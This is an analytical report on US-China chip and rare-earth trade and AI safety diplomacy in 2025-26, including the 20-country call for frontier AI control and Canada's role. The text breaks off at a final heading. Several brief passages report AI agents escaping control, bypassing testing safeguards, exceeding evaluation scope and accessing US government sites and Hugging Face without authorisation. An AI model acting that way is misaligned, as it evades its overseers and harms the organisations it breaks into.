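The United States and China offer a harder test of whether commercial interests restrain governments than Britain and South Korea, which are much smaller than the partners they might confront. In 2024, before the tariff war, about 7% of American goods exports went to China, worth about 0.5% of US GDP. About 15% of Chinese exports went to the United States, worth just under 3% of China's GDP. Two products, chips and rare earths, have influenced American policy far more than one would expect from these totals, which imply that Washington could confront Beijing over AI at little economic cost.

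### What each country sells the other

American customs figures understate American companies' chip sales to China, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips these companies design. Company accounts are a better guide. Nvidia, Qualcomm, Intel and AMD together reported about $57 billion of revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong for 2024 (for Nvidia, the year to January 2025). This revenue equaled about 0.2% of American GDP, and most of it came from phones, computers and other products unrelated to frontier AI.

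Nvidia designs the chips that developers use to train most frontier models. China provided 26% of its revenue in the financial year ending January 2022, the last full one before the United States began restricting AI chips. Three years later the share had halved to 13%, but Nvidia's sales in China had grown from about $7 billion to $17 billion because the company was growing very fast and kept designing weaker chips that complied with the rules. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

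Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and hard drives. According to the US Geological Survey, imports met about 80% of American demand for rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, and about 70% of those imports had come from China in the preceding years. China also refines about 90% of the world's supply. The American import bill was only about $170 million, a hundredth of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, though this excludes imported magnets and parts that contain them. Although that sum is tiny for the United States, car plants can't run without the magnets.

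Chip controls differ from the confrontations in earlier sections because they hurt American exporters even if China does not retaliate. Washington might relax them because it wants the sales, fears losing access to China's rare earths, or believes that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology.

### The reversals on Nvidia's chips

| Date | American measure | State of the trade dispute |
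|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | New licence requirement halts sales of Nvidia's H20 | Both sides raise tariffs above 100%; China restricts seven rare earths |
| May to July 2025 | Limits on chip-design software, later removed | China is slow to release rare earths, then agrees to speed up |
| July and August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 for a promised 15% of the revenue | Talks on extending a tariff truce |
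| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | China suspends its newest rare-earth controls for a year |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Permission to sell the stronger H200 for 25% of the revenue | Truce in force, presidential visits planned |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote access to American chips | The two presidents meet three days later |

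Rare earths probably explain the reversal on the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington had included the chip in its agreement with China on magnets. Huang had also been lobbying Trump, and Nvidia had written off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and commitments. But Nvidia was already losing those sales in April, whereas by July the shortage of magnets had reached American factories. Ford had shut a plant in Chicago for a week in May.

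The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. In late September the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls that covered some goods made abroad, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. The two presidents reached a deal in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths. In return the United States suspended the September extension of its export controls.

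China has not fully given up this leverage. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, it again promised to address shortages of materials including yttrium and neodymium (S&P Global, 2026). American officials were still complaining in September that deliveries fell short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

Trump's decision to approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, is harder to attribute to rare earths. The United States and China had already agreed to a truce, and China made no visible concession in return for the chips. Trump presented the decision as good for American jobs and taxpayers. He may also have wanted to keep relations friendly during the truce, but the export motive seems stronger here.

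The third motive for chip sales is to keep China reliant on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Opponents reply that the chips help China train better models now, and that Beijing intends to replace them as soon as it can. Nvidia, which profits from the sales, has promoted the reliance argument heavily.

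The terms of the sales suggest that making Chinese developers reliant on American chips was not the main aim. A government with that aim would keep the chips cheap, whereas a charge of 15% or 25% makes Huawei's chips more attractive. Beijing has also refused to cooperate, and its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 within weeks of the reversal. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which was still the best chip China could buy under licence (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

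### Measures that Washington held back

Besides its public reversals, the government seems to have postponed other measures before they took effect. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that officials had told the Commerce Department to avoid tough new export controls on China during the trade talks. In December it reported that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's main spy agency over the hacking of American telecoms companies. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved several technology restrictions before Trump's visit to Beijing, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations.

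Both governments showed restraint. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, concluded that both put the truce first at the May summit, and noted that neither had announced new export controls or tariffs. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Beijing as trying to prevent new American measures while it deals with economic problems at home.

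Trump has provided some of the most direct evidence of anticipatory restraint in these disputes. In November 2026 Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of diverting them to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). "I understand both sides of it," he said. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account, saying that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025.

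The administration nevertheless tightened its controls on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and requires additional licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The Megaspeed affair and pressure from Congress had made it embarrassing to do nothing. The truce survived, so Washington may have overestimated how much damage its earlier measures would have done.

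### Two years without talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the two governments held no second round of AI talks for more than two years.

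By July 2026 the two sides had planned a new round of talks for September. On 22 July, American officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Distilling means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Bessent warned of sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had gained illegal access to American chips. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models in response. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI talks and the presidents' next meeting.

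Both meetings went ahead. In mid-September Bessent said he was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that on 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. They discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

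Trade therefore seems to have helped the safety talks in one respect. Senior officials from the two governments were meeting regularly to maintain their truce, so they could add AI to the agenda. The summer's escapes by AI agents had also made the subject more urgent.

### What the presidents agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November. It also includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, but nothing about the copying of models or access to chips. The governments also extended their trade truce by two months.

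Xi asked for somewhat more on AI safety than Trump did. He proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). Xi also wanted the United States to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026, *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi*).

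Before the next summit, Bessent described a more useful agenda. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would at least show each government what the other tests for, but it would not require any company to run the tests.

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little of this in public. Trump said the two leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover a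 civilian model that escapes its developer's control. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) called it "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

### Why Washington pressed harder over theft and chips

The United States has used export controls, investigations and threats of sanctions against China over chips and copied models. It has mostly approached AI safety through cooperative proposals that require little of China. Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous", but the United States has not publicly threatened a Chinese developer for failing to test a model.

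Fear of losing exports does not explain this difference well. Chip controls cost American companies sales directly, and the July threats risked Chinese retaliation, whereas a public demand that Moonshot test its models would have cost Nvidia nothing. Beijing might have resented the demand as interference, as it resented Australia's call for a COVID-19 inquiry, but Washington was evidently willing to offend Beijing, since it threatened sanctions.

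Trump's own views explain more. He told reporters in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, and he has argued that regulating American companies would help China overtake them. He can't easily demand mandatory testing in China while opposing it at home, because Xi could ask for the same in return. American developers' records would also have made such a demand awkward. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* noted that by September, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation, as had Moonshot's Kimi K3.

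Law and lobbying also matter. Anthropic can say what it lost if a rival copied its model, and the Treasury and Commerce departments already have powers to act on such complaints. No American agency has comparable powers over a foreign developer that merely takes too many risks. It would probably take a serious accident involving a Chinese model to produce a group of victims who press their case as hard.

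Some American officials would reject the distinction between chips and safety. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which would make chip controls a safety policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in September, calling for slower AI development and cooperation with China but also for keeping the chip restrictions. The administration's behaviour only partly fits Bessent's view, since it would be unlikely to have approved the H200 if it regarded chips mainly as a safety problem.

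Commercial interests therefore did restrain Washington, but mainly in its export controls. That restraint also reduced safety if the controls make the world safer, but not if they mainly slow a competitor.

### The Chinese fear of containment

Beijing has reason to suspect that talks on AI safety could serve to hold back its industry. If both countries agreed to stop training more powerful models today, the United States would keep its lead. Checking compliance might also require inspectors to count the chips in Chinese data centres, and Washington would learn from the count how well its export controls were working.

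Proposals like Amodei's strengthen this suspicion because they combine a slowdown with restrictions aimed at China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry responded to his essay by condemning "fearmongering" and that the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". China has also accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

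The accusation is convenient for a government that wants its companies to catch up, but Chinese officials don't seem to be dismissing the danger. Thorbecke notes that the AI safety framework Beijing published in September explicitly includes loss of control. Tencent and DeepSeek have recently had outsiders evaluate the risks of their models. Chinese officials can believe that AI is dangerous and still doubt that the United States is proposing limits for that reason.

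### Should safety talks be separate from trade talks?

One argument for keeping AI safety talks separate from trade talks is that both countries would suffer from an escaped model or an engineered pathogen, so neither should need a tariff cut in exchange for warning the other. Another is that if safety is part of a larger bargain, either side can suspend it in a quarrel about something else. China suspended climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Supporters of strict chip controls also have a reason to favour separation, because it gives Beijing less opportunity to ask for better chips in return for safety promises that are hard to check.

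The same history shows that talks can break down even when they are kept separate from trade. China suspended talks on climate and arms control, though neither was part of a trade deal. A separate agenda helps only if both governments want to protect it.

Keeping chip sales out of the safety talks also gives up leverage. China wants better chips, and an offer to sell them might persuade it to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. The two subjects are also hard to separate, because any limit on training large models would probably require tracking chips, and talks on enforcement would soon turn to who has them. Washington's November rule already makes overseas data centres report which companies use American chips. A safety agreement might need much the same information, but Beijing is unlikely to see it as neutral when the United States collects it to enforce export controls.

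In September the two governments tried to partly separate AI safety from trade. They kept chip export controls out of their AI talks but held those talks within their trade consultations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This arrangement produced an incident channel. A bargain that included chips might have produced more, but offering the H200 would probably have gained little, because Chinese companies could already apply for it and ordered few. Washington would have had to offer something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which it has refused to sell to China even in exchange for trade concessions.

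## The 2026 call for control of frontier AI and Canada's part in it

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for much tighter control of frontier AI than Xi Jinping and Donald Trump went on to discuss after Xi arrived in Washington two days later. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the statement for the UN General Assembly's busiest week. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Canada did, although it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States and had dropped its digital services tax under American pressure the year before.

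### What the leaders asked for

The statement, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

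The wording leaves unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The leaders addressed that request to companies, which can't impose legal duties on themselves. If each signatory required tests in its own market, as the EU already does for the most advanced models, Washington would face more foreign laws of a familiar kind. If the United States had to require them, the leaders were asking Washington to change its own policy, which is far more provocative.

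The proposed institution could burden Washington the most, because verification would mean outsiders checking what American laboratories do. Støre compared AI to nuclear technology and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). But the leaders asked countries only to explore the idea.

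*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. News reports a day later gave 21 countries. Another country may have joined overnight, or the reporters may have counted Finland twice because both its president and its prime minister signed.

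Stanciuc named Britain, France, Japan and India among the absent AI powers on 22 September. The statement remained open to other leaders. France's absence is odd because its government had just asked the UN Security Council to discuss AI and security. France also held the presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies that includes the United States. Støre said France was working on ideas there and that a G7 agreement would bring in the Americans. President Emmanuel Macron may therefore have wanted to avoid joining a statement that the United States had not joined, much as Britain did before its G20 presidency.

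### How the leaders recruited one another

According to Digi.no, the idea came about a week before the launch, at a dinner in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, where European leaders had gathered to discuss the Arctic. Støre was already calling other leaders about AI. Executives at several large AI companies had said that development should slow down, and a researcher at Anthropic had just publicly warned about its speed. Støre argued in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

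A week of phone calls followed. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), reports that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. Støre said the answer came within 10 minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on St Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland.

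Ten minutes is not long enough for trade officials to work out which exports Washington might target, so Carney had either already considered the risk or thought it was negligible. But the story comes from Støre, who had an interest in making recruitment sound easy. Leaders who turned him down have had no reason to tell their own stories, so his account is little evidence of whether anyone refused for fear of tariffs.

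When a broadcaster asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a petition changes, he more or less conceded that its effect would be limited. He said Norway had little choice but to use diplomacy, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

### Did the signatories depend less on the American market?

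The table compares six of the first signatories with five countries that were not among them. The figures cover goods only and are rounded from official statistics for 2024 (for India, the financial year to March 2025).

| Country | Among the first signatories? | Share of goods exports going to the US | Value of those exports as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | about 76% | about 19% |
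| Ireland | Yes | about 32% | about 13% |
| Singapore | Yes | about 10% | about 8% |
| Germany | Yes | about 10% | just under 4% |
| Norway | Yes | about 3.5% | just over 1% |
| Australia | Yes | under 5% | under 1% |
| Mexico | No | about 83% | about 27% |
| South Korea | No | about 19% | about 7% |
| Japan | No | about 20% | about 3.5% |
| United Kingdom | No | about 16% | about 2% |
| India | No | about 20% | about 2% |

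The two measures of dependence on the US market give opposite results. The median signatory sends about 10% of its exports to the United States and the median absentee about 20%, as one would expect if export dependence kept governments quiet. But those exports are worth about 6% of GDP for the median signatory and only 3.5% for the median absentee. The share of GDP is the better guide to what a country could lose, so the trade explanation fits rather poorly here.

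I wouldn't be surprised if a different choice of countries reversed either result.

If Mexico had been the only additional signatory, the median would have been about 8% of GDP for the signatories and under 3% for the others. The GDP figures also exaggerate the stakes for Ireland, because of its American-owned drug factories, and for Singapore, because many of its exports are goods from elsewhere that pass through its port.

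Countries may also be missing from the list for reasons unrelated to trade. Støre and Stubb had a week, and they may never have asked Mexico. Sweden, the only Nordic country not on the list, had held a general election eight days before the launch. Britain wanted to mediate, and South Korea was trying to build its own frontier models. Signing carried so little risk that even a government very afraid of tariffs might have done it, so the list isn't evidence of how the same governments would behave if they had to pass a law or fine a company.

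Security dependence does not explain the list well either. Finland, Estonia and Latvia all signed, though they border Russia and rely on the United States, through NATO, to help defend them. Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, also signed. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres that need American permission to import Nvidia's chips, so it is one of the signatories with the most to lose from retaliation by the US Commerce Department.

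Norway had more at stake than its exports. Its sovereign wealth fund has about half its money in the United States, roughly twice Norway's GDP, and large American technology companies are among its biggest holdings. Rules that lowered those companies' profits would cost Norway far more than a tariff on its salmon.

Some signatories, including Australia, export more to China than to the United States, but they had less reason to worry about Beijing's reaction because the call's third request was close to something China did not oppose. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China did not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN.

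### Canada's exposure to Washington

A tariff that cut Canada's exports to the United States by a tenth would cost it sales worth about 1.9% of GDP, compared with about 0.1% for Norway. Washington had several ways to impose that cost. Its 2025 tariffs on Canadian steel, aluminium, cars and lumber had survived the Supreme Court's ruling. Most other Canadian goods escaped Trump's tariffs because of the North American trade agreement, which any member can leave with six months' notice. A joint review of that agreement fell due on 1 July 2026. If one country declines to extend it, the three must review it every year until it expires in 2036, and Canadian exporters would face renewed uncertainty each time.

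Carney had already seen how Trump could respond to a speech. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should act together against great powers that use trade as a weapon. Trump replied that Canada lived because of the United States and withdrew Carney's invitation to join his Board of Peace. Days later he threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China. The official reason was to stop Chinese goods from reaching the American market through Canada, but the timing would have made most prime ministers more careful.

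Canada signed anyway, and its experience with the digital services tax may help explain why. Unlike the tax, which was about to cost American companies a lot of money, the September call cost them nothing. Dropping the tax had also brought Canada little relief, so Carney had less reason to think that staying silent on AI would lead to better treatment. He had won the 2025 election by promising to stand up to Trump, and he had set a goal of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. Given those commitments, working with Europeans on a subject Washington would rather avoid had some political benefit for him at home.

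### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canadians also had a recent reason to distrust AI companies' judgement. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the posts did not show the credible and imminent danger its policy required before telling them. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

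When this became public, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. He said afterwards that he was disappointed because they had brought no substantial new measures, and that all options were open. Within days OpenAI promised to report threats to the police more readily and to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

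Of the governments that signed the September call, Canada depended most on the American market, yet it confronted OpenAI, a leading American developer. This does not appear to have led to any American trade threat. As with the Grok images in Britain, there were real victims and the company had an easy remedy. Canada asked OpenAI to call the police sooner, a much smaller demand than proving that a model is safe before release.

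Canada had been slower to legislate. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and Solomon said soon after taking office that the government would put less emphasis on regulation. So when Carney called for mandatory testing in September, he was apparently asking foreign companies for something Canadian law did not require.

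### Carney's technology stability board

Carney's main proposal was a global body to set norms and limits for AI. Zeff and colleagues call it a "technology stability" body, a name that echoes the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018.

Such a body might work like the older board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. The older board publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators then make those banks hold extra capital. It has no legal power over its members and relies on them to turn its standards into law and to review one another's progress. An AI version could name the developers whose models pose the greatest danger and recommend extra tests for them. If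 American regulators ignored the recommendation, the AI body could do little more than report that they had.

Canada has tried to keep the United States involved. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of the two companies proposed an American-led coalition to set AI rules at the G7 summit in June 2026, and that Canada agreed to the idea. The discussion produced nothing binding. On 22 September, Solomon said he had been talking to his foreign counterparts about a safety organisation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). A board modelled on the financial one would give Washington a seat and a say over its standards, so the proposal is much less confrontational than a club of countries writing rules for American companies without the United States.

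Carney called for coordinated oversight of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, a day after meeting Xi. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he proposed ways of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. The Canadian account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable. Trump had threatened Canada in January over its dealings with China, so meeting Xi was probably a bigger risk than anything Carney said in China about AI.

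On 3 December Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set up the board very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The proposal has some support in Europe. Uuk reports that the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November, asking them to enforce the AI Act fully, also urged them to back the proposal.

### The American reaction

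*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI when the leaders issued their call. Støre told the *Journal* he had heard from Trump that only beating China mattered. But the administration apparently did not threaten any signatory with a tariff over the call, although Trump had threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes three months earlier.

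The administration instead endorsed a much weaker alternative. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. The September call had asked for independent evaluators and for governments to share incident reports, and the commitment provides for neither.

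### Why signing carried little risk

The signatories couldn't know in advance that Trump would leave them alone, but they had reason to expect it. None of the countries that signed the 2025 Paris declaration without the United States seems to have suffered for it. A statement also gives the U.S. Trade Representative very little to use in a Section 301 case.

The number of signatories also helped. Eight were EU members, and the United States normally sets tariffs for the EU as a whole, so punishing Ireland for signing would have meant punishing France and Italy, which had not signed. This protection is imperfect, because Trump has threatened Spain individually over its military spending. Norway and Canada did not have even that protection. If the United States had wanted to punish one signatory as a warning to the others, Canada would have been the obvious choice, and the other 19 countries'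 signatures would not have made a tariff on Canadian cars any harder to impose.

The leaders also avoided accusing anyone. Their text mentions AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but it does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents had done so that summer. It also names no country, whereas Australia's 2020 call for a COVID-19 inquiry, made almost alone, had singled out China.

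The incidents made the call harder to dismiss as an attack on American companies, and warnings from those companies' own executives also supported it. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed days after the launch that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The US government was by then one of the victims, which made it difficult for American officials to claim that foreigners had invented the problem, though they could still argue that foreign rules were the wrong answer.

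### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the next attempt, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies signed it. All of these governments except France's had also signed the September call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies and leaves the declaration open to others.

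The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository, which could hold test methods as well as results. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. If they keep these promises, a small country's regulator could learn a good deal about models it cannot test itself.

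But the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA considered it too weak. The signatories commit to independent evaluation and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In the United States, however, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the Trump administration does not want to set such standards, so an independent evaluator might have little to check the companies against.

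The official French and Canadian texts list the same areas in which the participants agreed that they urgently needed results, including transparency and incident reporting, except that the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists verification. This may only be a leftover from an earlier draft, but verification is probably the item Washington would like least, because it would require someone outside a company to check what the company says.

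The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. His attendance suggests that Washington did not regard the meeting as hostile, and retaliating against Canada for signing would have been awkward when OpenAI and Microsoft had signed the same text. In return, the organisers asked for less. In September, 20 countries had called for mandatory testing without the companies' agreement. In November, six countries got several leading developers to agree, but only to meet standards that each national authority could choose whether to set.

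### The EU's push after the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The EU then renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weaker Trump would make one easier to reach, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to take up global rules with the new Congress, though not quickly. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She said international incidents like the hack of Hugging Face, an AI company, by OpenAI's agents were likely to happen again.

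The timing suggests that European officials pay attention to how much resistance they expect from Washington. It doesn't show that they were afraid of tariffs, because a government that cared only about whether its effort succeeded would also wait until its opponent was weaker. Von der Leyen had also already signed the September call, six weeks before the elections. The elections did little to reduce the tariff threat, because Trump can impose tariffs under existing laws and veto attempts by Congress to stop him.

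A pact would harm Washington's interests only if it bound American developers, and the EU has not published terms that would do so. For now, the AI Act puts more pressure on those developers than the proposed pact does, because the Commission can already fine them.

### The UN request

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His deadline and his request for oversight went further than the September call, in which the leaders had suggested exploring an institution.

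This would probably require more of Washington than any of the other proposals if countries agreed to it, because independent overseers would need some access to American developers. Guterres was freer to ask because he has no exporters to protect, although the United States is the largest contributor to the UN's budget and has been cutting its payments. He can't compel anyone to agree, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade first the governments that do have exporters to protect and then Trump.

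## What studies of many countries find about trade and political silence

The AI disputes of 2025 and 2026 are too few, and governments' motives in them too mixed, to measure how much trade matters. Economists and political scientists have compared far more countries over longer periods, mostly on human rights and mostly with China as the large export market. They have studied whether a country's exports fall after its government offends a trading partner, and whether governments treat a partner more leniently when they depend on it for exports.

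### Does offending a large customer cost exports?

The best-known evidence on lost sales comes from foreign leaders' meetings with the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader whom the Chinese government regards as a separatist. In *Paying a visit*, Fuchs and Klann (2013) studied exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. They started from the gravity model, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. They compared each country's exports after a meeting to its exports in other years.

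In their 2010 working paper, Fuchs and Klann estimate that a meeting between the Dalai Lama and a country's head of state or government reduced that country's exports to China by 16.9% or 8.1%, depending on the statistical method. The drop lasted for the year of the meeting and the year after. The effect appears only from 2002, when Hu Jintao became China's leader. A visit by the Dalai Lama without an official meeting had no clear effect.

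Germany's goods exports to China were worth just under 3% of its GDP in 2019. If they had fallen by 8% to 17%, Germany would have lost sales worth 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP a year for up to two years, until its exporters found other buyers. That would have been a modest loss for the country, though a painful one for the exporters.

Machinery and transport equipment accounted for most of the effect, and higher tariffs do not seem to explain it. Governments often negotiate such sales during state visits and trade missions, which China can easily cancel. After French President Nicolas Sarkozy met the Dalai Lama in December 2008, two Chinese trade delegations to Europe skipped France. The first signed deals worth $15 billion in other European countries.

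These estimates cover only leaders who went ahead with a meeting. Leaders who expected a harsher punishment presumably stayed away, so the average may understate what they would have faced. The Dalai Lama remarked in 2008 that most politicians met him before they took office and avoided him afterwards. In 2007, John Key of New Zealand criticised his government for not receiving the Dalai Lama. New Zealand then signed a free trade agreement with China, and in 2009 Key, by then prime minister, declined to meet the Dalai Lama. This probably had more to do with Key's new responsibilities than with any change in his views on Tibet, though a prime minister has reasons besides trade to avoid a quarrel.

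Later work narrowed the result. In *State Control and the Effects of Foreign Relations on Bilateral Trade*, Davis, Fuchs and Johnson (2017) compared imports by China's state-owned and private companies between 1993 and 2012. They measured tension by counting the other government's hostile acts reported in the news and weighting them by severity, so expelling a diplomat counted more than a verbal complaint. When this measure rose by 1%, state-owned companies' imports from that country fell by 0.12% the following year, while private companies' imports did not clearly change.

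Davis and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with Japan's detention of a Chinese fishing captain in 2010, which raised the measure by 218%. They predict that state-owned companies' imports from Japan would fall by 26.2%, which they calculate by multiplying the effect of a 1% rise by 218. That method overstates the effect of such a large change. Their model uses logarithms, so the predicted fall is about 13%.

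One explanation is that managers of state-owned companies often owe their jobs and cheap loans to the government, so they go along with its foreign policy. The evidence is mixed. After hostile acts by a foreign military, state-owned and private Chinese companies did not differ reliably in how they responded. In India, private companies cut their imports almost as much as state-owned ones when tension between governments rose.

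Davis and colleagues found no sign that political tension reduced American imports, which fits their argument because the US government owns few companies. But American presidents rarely used tariffs to punish political disagreements between 1993 and 2012. Donald Trump has since used them this way, which shows that a president can restrict trade over political disagreements without state-owned companies.

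### Does trade change how governments vote?

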